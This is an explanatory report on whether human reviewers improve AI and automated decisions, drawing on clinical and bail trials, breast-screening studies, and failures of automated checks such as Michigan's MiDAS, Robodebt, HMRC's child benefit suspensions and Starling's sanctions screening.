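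An organisation could also plant test errors among real cases to keep reviewers alert. Similarly, airport software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The medical trials used planted errors to measure physicians' performance, so they don't show whether regular tests would improve it. If a bank's analyst reviews 400 flags a week and two are wrong, planting eight more errors each week would give her five times as many to catch and take about 48 minutes of her time. After three months, the bank would have about 100 test results for her, enough to tell a reviewer who catches half of the errors from one who catches a fifth.

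The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, or analysts would learn to spot the tests. The bank would also need to intercept their answers so that a missed test never blocked a customer's payment. Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures reduce trust is reasonable, but a little less trust may be useful if analysts currently trust the model too much. The bank could check whether trust has fallen too far by counting whether analysts overturn correct flags more often.

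Changing reviewers' first experiences with a system may also help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. A new analyst who sees only correct flags in her first week is in the same position as the radiologists after their first ten mammograms. The bank could instead begin her training with real cases that the model got wrong, though none of these trials tested that approach.

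### What written cases can't show

Most randomised evidence on AI and diagnosis comes from written cases or similarly structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In such studies, researchers know the right answer and can control the AI's mistakes. But a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a fraud analyst can phone the customer. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well reviewers catch mistakes when they have time to make these checks.

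Trials may also overestimate how well reviewers catch mistakes. A physician who finds an obvious error in the second of six trial cases has more reason to keep looking than an analyst who hasn't seen one for days. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, and their sessions last only an hour or so, while habits can change over much longer periods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier practice, which a shorter trial would have missed.

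A field experiment at a bank could settle much of this. For at least six months, software would randomly assign each flagged payment to one of three procedures: the analyst would see the AI's recommendation before deciding, give her own verdict before seeing it, or decide without a recommendation. To establish which payments were fraudulent, a separate team would then investigate a random sample of all the cases, including undisputed ones, without knowing the procedure or the analyst's verdict.

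Each month, the bank would count the AI errors that analysts caught and the correct recommendations they overturned. It would use the group without recommendations to check whether analysts would have made the same mistakes anyway. To tell whether judging first raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 65%, the bank would need about 170 AI errors under each procedure. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, each procedure would need about 8,500 investigated cases, and somewhat more because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar.

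A hospital could run the same comparison, but it couldn't ethically plant dangerous advice in real patients' care. It would have to wait for the AI to make its own errors and follow patients long enough to discover them, which could take years for a disease such as cancer.

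## Does a person with AI decide better than AI alone?

A reviewer who catches some of an AI's mistakes can still make its decisions worse overall by overturning correct ones. Doctors using AI have done no better than AI alone in tests on written medical cases, but judges have done better than a simple risk score. In breast screening, the best trials support using fewer human readers but not removing them all.

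### When an override helps

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a payment, and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides 80 of the 1,000. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If 50 of the overrides correct errors, the other 30 create new ones, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If only 30 correct errors, the other 50 create new ones, and accuracy falls to 88%.

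More generally, if the AI makes *E* errors and the reviewer overrides *k* decisions, of which *c* were wrong, the number of errors afterwards is:

E − c + (k − c) = E + k − 2c

This is less than *E* only if *c* is more than half of *k*, so overrides raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrode. A bank that counted only the mistakes its reviewer caught would credit her with catching 30 in the second case, even though she made its decisions worse. When a diagnosis has many possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Overrides then raise accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she makes wrong.

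The more accurate the AI is, the fewer of its right answers a reviewer can overturn before she makes the results worse. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and she corrects half of its errors, she adds as many errors as she removes when she overturns one right answer in 18. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and she still corrects half, she reaches that point at about one in 200.

The threshold of one half applies only when both kinds of error are equally harmful. Suppose a missed cancer does nine times as much harm as a needless recall, in which a healthy woman has to return for more tests. A reviewer who clears a scan that the AI flagged prevents one unit of harm if the AI was wrong but causes nine if it was right, so these overrides reduce harm overall only if more than 90% of them are right. Overrides that flag scans the AI cleared reduce harm if more than 10% are right. In general, if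 a missed case does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, clearing flags helps only if the share of right overrides is above *M*/(*M* + *F*), and adding flags helps only if it is above *F*/(*M* + *F*).

| What the 80 overrides did | Right overrides | Accuracy | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared the AI's flags | 50 | Rises to 92% | Rises by 220 |
| Added flags the AI had missed | 30 | Falls to 88% | Falls by 220 |

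A hospital that compared these reviewers by accuracy would keep the wrong one.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Specialists in medical computing long expected a person and a computer together to outperform either alone, an idea that *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* calls the "fundamental theorem of informatics". Two results from 2024 cast doubt on it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The override condition may explain this, since a person who is less accurate than the AI will usually be wrong when they disagree with it.

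In a trial by Goh and colleagues, an AI model alone scored significantly higher on written cases than physicians who were using it. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues report that the AI's median score was 92%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources. One proposed explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model well.

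Everett's trial tested a remedy on the same cases, using a version of GPT-4 that compared its answers with the clinician's and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the AI or the clinician answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The better tool seems to have closed most of the gap. Experience may also have helped, since only 8% of these clinicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

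The difference between clinicians with AI and AI alone was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they performed equally well. The researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points between its groups. The AI helped clinicians mostly by helping them avoid very poor answers. That is useful for a hospital whose clinicians already make the decisions, but it doesn't show that the clinicians add anything to the AI.

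Written cases also favour the AI, because the doctor can't examine the patient and can add only her judgement. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* compares such tests to licensing exams and calls for studies with real patients. It adds that many participants had never used an advanced AI system.

### Breast screening with fewer readers

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms needed two readers. One radiologist read mammograms with an AI risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

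*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
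|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Using a single reader for every image would have cut reading by 50%, so most images must have had only one reader. Sánchez notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller increase in detection, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

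Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They are often aggressive, so they are a good measure of what screening misses. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93), but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

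The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers of any kind. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, and the expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many would never have caused harm.

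MASAI is good evidence for using fewer readers, but it didn't test AI deciding alone. A radiologist read every image, and the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't.

In a Spanish trial, AI cleared the mammograms it rated low risk without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists read only about a third of the images, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by about 15%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer (2026). The same women's images also went through standard double reading, so nobody's care depended on the AI alone.

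The AI was the sole check on the low-risk images in that procedure, so the result gives some support for letting AI decide alone within limits. But the extra cancers were found in the images that radiologists read, and the overall increase doesn't show how many cancers the AI missed in the images it cleared. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists entirely. It also finds that AI's accuracy varied so much between studies that a screening programme should test a system on its own patients.

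### Overrides in British breast screening

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography AI found 54% of cancers in past images from Britain's National Health Service, including cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, while the first human reader had found 44%. The AI cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women, 94.3% compared with 95.2%. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones.

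*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) then tested what happens when people can overrule the same system. The researchers used past images from about 45,600 women at two centres and replaced the second human reader with the AI. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. At one centre, the pair also reviewed cases that the AI and the first reader both wanted to recall. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer, and the decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

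The pairs correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it flagged a healthy woman for recall. They wrongly overruled it 93 times when the woman had cancer or was later diagnosed with it. About 96% of the overrides were right, which easily meets the condition for improving accuracy. But every override cleared a woman the AI had flagged, so the overrides did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. Many women would probably put the ratio higher.

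That calculation is too harsh on the readers, because some of the 93 recalls might not have found the cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. Excluding those 36 raises the break-even ratio to about 40. The original screening had found only 13 of the 93 cancers. The other 80 were found later, so a recall would have had to detect them at an earlier, less obvious stage.

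Overall, the AI and human readers together did about as well as two human readers, with roughly 40% less reading time. But the AI's apparent ability to find cancers early largely disappeared in the final review. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the interval cancers before that review, and only 9% were still marked for recall afterwards.

The readers could look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI couldn't, and this may have misled them in some cases. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to a pair under this arrangement. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed a suspicious area because it hadn't changed. The AI also made more false marks than usual on these women's images, which may have made its correct marks less convincing.

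### Judges with a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw this recommendation in a random half of cases.

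Judges agreed with the AI's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 76% when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

Accuracy was difficult to measure because nobody can observe how a person required to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves this problem for comparing judges with and without the score, because both groups of defendants should include about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If judges with the score correctly release ten fewer of those people per 1,000 defendants, they must be requiring needless bail from ten more.

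The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used the observed outcomes to calculate the best and worst results it could have produced. Even in the best case, the formula would have required needless bail more often than the judges did. When judges saw the recommendation and rejected it, their decision was usually more lenient than the one recommended. They released 162 people for whom the formula recommended bail, and required bail from 70 for whom it recommended release.

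The comparison again depends on how bad each error is. If the concern is missed court dates, judges are preferable to the formula when a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the concern is violent crime, they are preferable when a needless bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime by someone released. Some people would set that ratio lower, since a violent crime may be far worse than a bail order. Below these thresholds, the data can't show which is better, and they didn't show the formula to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

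These are interim results from 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report. The average may also hide differences between groups. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. The lack of a clear overall benefit fits the wider research reviewed in *Man and Machine* (2026), which concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

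The formula is much simpler than a modern AI model. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an older language model, on the same facts about each person. It too would have required needless bail more often than the judges did. A stronger model might do better, but it would still have only the information in the file.

### What makes a reviewer useful

A reviewer can help if she has relevant information that the AI lacks, such as what someone says at a bail hearing. But extra information doesn't guarantee better overrides, as the British readers who had access to earlier mammograms showed. An organisation should therefore check whether the information improves its reviewers' overrides.

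A reviewer needs to know when to trust her own judgement over the AI's. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, she is right in 80%, and both are wrong in 4%. Then only the AI is wrong in 6% of cases, and only she is wrong in 16%. If she overrides the AI whenever they disagree, the final decisions are all hers and accuracy falls to 80%. But if she overrides it in half of the disagreements where she is right and a tenth of those where she is wrong, accuracy rises to 91.4%. A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than the AI and still improve its decisions, as long as her confidence is a good guide to which of them is right.

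An organisation can make this easier by choosing which cases the reviewer sees. Everett and colleagues describe earlier work by Wilder and others, who trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to pass cases to them. The gains from such selection may be small if the AI does little to improve decisions. In the Wisconsin trial, the best rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found would have shown judges the recommendation only for people with several high risk scores, and would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

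### How to test a reviewer against AI alone

None of these studies randomly assigned real cases to an AI whose decision took effect without review or to the same AI with a reviewer who could override it. Utah's prescription pilots won't provide that comparison either, because they remove advance review in stages instead of at random.

An organisation may not need to remove its reviewer to find out whether she and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI answers first, the two arrangements produce different decisions only when she overrides it. A bank could record the AI's answer, have a separate team investigate a random sample of overrides, and count how often she was right. About 200 overrides would usually be enough to tell a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. The bank should count the flags she clears separately from the flags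 she adds, because each has its own threshold for how often she must be right.

This method doesn't measure the harm from waiting for a review, and it doesn't work when nobody can find out what would have happened under the other decision. A randomised trial would address both problems. A health service could randomly assign patients to AI alone or to AI plus a reviewer with a normal workload, then compare the health of all patients in the two groups, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI. The first trial should use a task where AI has already passed tests and mistakes do limited harm.

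For breast screening, the next step after MASAI would be to assign the images with the lowest risk scores either to one radiologist or to none, and count interval cancers over the following two years. At MASAI's rate of interval cancers, a trial would need about 300,000 women in each group for a good chance of ruling out a 20% increase in these cancers, and more if they are rarer among women with low scores. MASAI ruled out a 20% increase partly because its AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. If the numbers had been equal, the plausible range would have extended to an increase of about a third.

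## What happens when nobody stands behind an automated check: fraud and compliance

None of those trials removed the reviewer from real cases, but government agencies and banks have run automated checks for years with little or no human review. Some of these checks led to false accusations, while others missed the people they were supposed to find and nobody noticed. The best-documented failures involved fixed rules or data matching rather than AI, so they can show what happens when an organisation removes the second check, but not how often an AI model would make mistakes.

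### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. The software could open a case, decide it, send the notices and start collecting the money. A contractor had recommended automation because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). Staff thought such findings were too harsh on claimants, and automation removed the check that their reluctance had provided.

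Under state law, a claimant commits fraud only if she is overpaid because of an intentional misstatement or omission. MiDAS could look for overpayments but had no way to establish intent.

The agency asked employers to break down each worker's quarterly pay by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the pay equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims $300 a week in unemployment benefits for the other eight. After averaging, she seems to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no earnings. MiDAS would flag $2,400 of benefits she was entitled to.

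The software then sent her a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally provided false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", MiDAS recorded fraud even if she had denied lying. It also recorded fraud if she answered that someone else had filed her claim or made her regular reports. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded fraud by default. The US Department of Labor found that a missing reply was the reason for most of the automated fraud findings it reviewed.

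MiDAS searched the previous six years of claims, so many people had no reason to expect a questionnaire. Those who had gone paperless received a generic email that told them to check their online account and didn't mention fraud. Letters went to the last address on file, even after earlier ones had come back undelivered. Claimants were sometimes careless too. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the federal case, admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails, and someone had checked her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

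After a finding, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number and no reference to each other. The agency used one to explain the overpayment and the other to accuse the claimant of misleading it, without explaining why it thought she had done so on purpose. She had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment otherwise, plus interest of 1% a month. The woman in the example would owe $12,000 for $2,400 of benefits that were rightfully hers. Cahoo was billed $7,095 for the overpayment and $28,380 for the penalty. If a claimant didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

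Penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

### What the state's review can prove

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from a first, partial review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The complete review gave a lower figure. In Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reported results for every fraud finding from the period that the claimant had not appealed:

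| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer resolved the case | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer opened the case and an investigator took part | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Investigators did not receive a random sample of cases, and theirs may have had better evidence, so the table doesn't show that they cut the error rate in half. The reviewers also reversed every finding that rested on a missing reply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Suppose 79% of the computer's findings and 20% of the investigators' rested on missing replies, and the reviewers reversed 30% of all other findings in both groups. The overall reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, the same as in the table, even though investigators did no better than the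 computer when a claimant had replied.

The state also said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a method that the Department of Labor later disallowed as a basis for such findings. Reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming, but the fraud findings were still unsound because the agency had not proved its accusations.

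It is also unclear which cases were decided by computer and which by staff. The review classed 64% of the cases as resolved by computer, but the agency had earlier estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might have resulted from "auto-adjudication". Staff who decided cases could use the same decision rules as the software. In plaintiff Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his old handwritten answers and opened an investigation. About four hours later, the software closed it with a finding of fraud. Another employee later swore that she had decided the case.

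The comparison is therefore weak evidence that adding a person helps. It is strong evidence that this isn't enough, because the state reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator took part. An investigator who applies the computer's rule to the same data will repeat its mistakes. Contact with claimants was more useful. In 15% of the reversals with staff involvement, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

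### The road to a settlement

Claimants sued state officials in federal court in April 2015, four months before the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings. The agency later agreed to keep the reforms it had since made, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Trained staff would review potential fraud, and the agency would send notices by post as well as email and wait until any appeal was over before collecting.

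Grant Bauserman's case shows why the last promise mattered. In December 2014, the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it concluded that he had been eligible all along, and later returned the money.

Bauserman and others sued for damages. In 2017, an appeals court ruled that they had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that Bauserman and one other plaintiff had sued in time. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the court held that people could seek money from the state for violating their right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to be heard. The dissenting judges objected that only the legislature could create such a remedy.

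Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had stopped the automated findings more than eight years earlier. About 3,200 people joined the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, for an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. The state's review had covered findings against 49,910 people, and the agency was separately refunding more than $20.8 million to those whose findings it reversed.

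The federal case went worse for the claimants. In 2020, the judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures had failed basic standards of due process, but refused to let the plaintiffs represent all of the thousands of people affected because the system had harmed them in different ways. Some had never received a notice, some had received a confusing one, and others had been harmed by the wage averaging.

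### The same arithmetic in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government made a similar mistake with Robodebt, a scheme to find overpaid welfare benefits. It took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she rightly claimed benefits. If she couldn't disprove this with old payslips, the government could treat the apparent overpayment as a debt.

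The scheme alleged debts, not fraud, but it also left recipients to disprove an assumption about when they had worked. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in Australia's Federal Court in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

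### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It matched its records against the Home Office's airline data to find claimants who had moved abroad. A pilot in 2024 went well, but the full rollout in 2025 went much worse after HMRC dropped an early check of payroll tax records that could show whether a parent was still working in Britain. The pilot figures below come from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), and the rollout outcome comes from The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

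| | Pilot, March–December 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | about 23,800 |
| Early check of payroll records | Yes, and it removed 12% of matches | No |
| Claimants found ineligible | 61% | 40% |

HMRC suspended payments without warning. The travel records included flights that people had booked but never taken, and one affected family had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had left from Belfast and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the British records showed no return.

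Dropping the payroll check probably doesn't explain the whole decline. If the check had again removed 12% of matches, about 2,900 families would have kept their payments. Even if all of them were eligible, the share of the remaining claimants found ineligible would have risen only to about 46%. Either the check would have removed many more matches this time, or the pilot had missed other problems. HMRC's Jonathan Athow told MPs that the pilot's size may explain why nobody spotted the Irish route, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

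Published counts of the eligible families differ. The Detail puts the number at about 13,700, with 500 cases still open in March 2026. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives the figure as "over 8000". HMRC restarted some payments automatically, so the larger figure may include families who never had to prove anything. The error rate also changed as replies came in. The share of resolved cases that were legitimate reached 71% by the end of December, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, but later fell to about 59%. Eligible families have the most reason to reply quickly, so an early count can overstate a check's error rate.

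The rollout was a success by HMRC's own measure. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. It also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 of them a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. An organisation that judges an automated check by the money it saves has little reason to notice the families who went without payments.

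### What carries over to AI

A modern AI model might avoid some of these mistakes. MiDAS could only sort multiple-choice answers, whereas a language model could read a claimant's explanation that she earned all her wages in April and ask her for a payslip. But it would still need a rule for people who don't reply. An agent that closes a customer's account because she ignored an email would repeat MiDAS's worst error.

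A fraud score measures how closely a case resembles past frauds, but like a mismatch in wages, that resemblance doesn't prove that the person lied. The federal judge in Michigan thought averaged wages were an acceptable reason to investigate, but not as the only basis for a finding of fraud. The same limit would be sensible for an AI score.

AI could make the damage harder to repair in one respect. Because MiDAS followed fixed rules, reviewers could identify every fraud finding it had made because someone didn't reply, and reverse them all. If a model had weighed dozens of details differently in each case, the state might have had to investigate all 62,784 cases from scratch.

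### A check that raised no alarm

People who are wrongly accused can at least complain. When a check wrongly lets someone through, there may be nobody to report the error.

Starling, a British app-based bank, used software to compare its customers' names with the official financial sanctions list. In January 2023, its compliance staff noticed that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. They found that, because of a setup error, it had since July 2017 compared customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residency. These made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. During those years, Starling grew from about 43,000 customers to about 3.6 million.

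An automated check that finds nothing may be broken, or there may be nothing to find. Very few bank customers are under sanctions, so the absence of a confirmed match is not suspicious. If a bank expects an average of 0.5 sanctioned people among its customers, the chance of finding none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, even when the software works perfectly.

False alarms are much more informative, because many innocent people share a name with someone on the list. After Starling fixed the software and rescreened 3.5 million customers, it got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. At that rate, 1,000 customers should produce about 14 alerts, and the chance of none is roughly one in a million. Anyone who had tracked the number of alerts would have known that something was wrong, but Starling had no such figures and no record of ever testing the software.

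A test would have been easy. If someone had entered a random name from the list as an imaginary customer, the software would have had a 98.7% chance of missing it. Such a test works even when real matches are too rare to reveal a fault.

Starling also had a warning in March 2021, when the FCA wrote that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to the country. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities' knowledge, and the FCA noted that it had given little justification for this. At least one sanctioned person opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

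Another of the bank's controls also failed unnoticed. It was meant to keep out people whose accounts Starling had closed over financial crime, but it didn't update properly, and 294 of them opened new accounts. By then, Starling had agreed with the FCA not to take on high-risk customers, but it opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 of them. Senior managers disagreed about which of them was responsible for the restriction, and nobody had told the engineers about it, even though they had to build it into the software. The FCA fined Starling almost £29 million for these breaches and the sanctions failures.

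An AI check could fail more subtly. Suppose a model recognises most names but stops matching those transliterated from Arabic. The number of alerts might fall by only a few per cent, which looks like ordinary variation. To detect this, the bank would need to count alerts separately for each kind of name and test each kind with planted examples.

### AI agents and money-laundering alerts

Once a bank fixes its screening, it has to review the alerts. When Starling rechecked almost four million past payments against sanctions lists, the software produced 795,712 alerts. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take about 80,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Anti-money-laundering systems, which look for suspicious patterns of payments, create a similar burden.

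This is why banks are interested in AI agents that clear alerts. The agent collects the customer's records, then either compares her date of birth and nationality with the listed person's or looks for an innocent explanation of her payments. It writes down its reasons and closes the alert or passes it to an analyst, who may report the customer to the authorities.

If the agent can close alerts by itself, it is the sole check on those it closes. Suppose ten of 48,000 alerts are real matches and the agent wrongly closes one. A reviewer who rechecks a random 5% of the closed alerts has only a 5% chance of finding it. Planting 200 realistic matches among the alerts would reveal much more, because an agent that misses a tenth of real matches would miss about 20 of the planted ones.

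Supervisors were complaining about badly cleared alerts before AI agents began clearing them. In its 2021 review of six app-based and other new banks, the FCA found "inconsistent or inadequate rationale for discounting alerts". An agent would probably be more consistent and would never leave the reason blank. But a supervisor would still have to check that the stated reason is true, because a well-written explanation can rest on a date of birth that the agent copied from the wrong record. In 2025, the European Banking Authority warned that firms were adopting automated compliance tools without enough expertise or oversight to use them properly.

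The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from July 2027, allows banks and other covered firms to make decisions with automated processes, including AI. These processes may use only data that the firm gathered under the regulation's rules for checking customers. The regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that some decisions are accurate and appropriate, including decisions to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, refuse a one-off transaction, or make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

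The rule on lighter checks is useful because no customer would complain about getting a lighter check. But the regulation doesn't list dismissing an alert among the decisions that need a person, so a bank could require an analyst to approve every account closure while its agent dismisses thousands of alerts alone. Whether supervisors will accept this may depend on whether they treat dismissing an alert as a decision to keep the customer.

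### When an appeal is enough

Michigan's claimants could appeal first to the agency, then to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the courts. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court gave this considerable weight. It noted that the remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and that the state took their money only months or years later, so they had a chance to object before they lost anything. The court held that two agency managers were immune from the suit because no earlier case had clearly made such a procedure unlawful. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

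Appeals are a weaker safeguard than a prior check because few people use them. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%, and few patients contest a health insurer's refusal. The state later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. If wrongly accused people appealed at the same 7% rate and always won, appeals would correct 7% of the wrongful findings, fewer than a reviewer who caught one in ten beforehand.

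Better notices would raise that share, but an appeal also takes time. Bauserman appealed promptly and was right, but the agency still took almost ten months to admit it. No appeal would have uncovered Starling's mistake.

An appeal can be enough when the person learns of the decision at once, can reverse it quickly and loses little in the meantime, as with most declined card payments. A fraud finding that adds a fourfold penalty meets none of these conditions when the notice goes to an old address. Stopping child benefit is a less clear case, since HMRC can repay what it withheld, but a family that relies on the money for food can't wait months for it.

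When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it began giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before stopping their payments. The delay costs little compared with the £60 million HMRC expected to save. Paying another £200 to each of the 9,600 ineligible claimants in the first rollout would have cost about £1.9 million.

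## When does a person's approval count as a decision?

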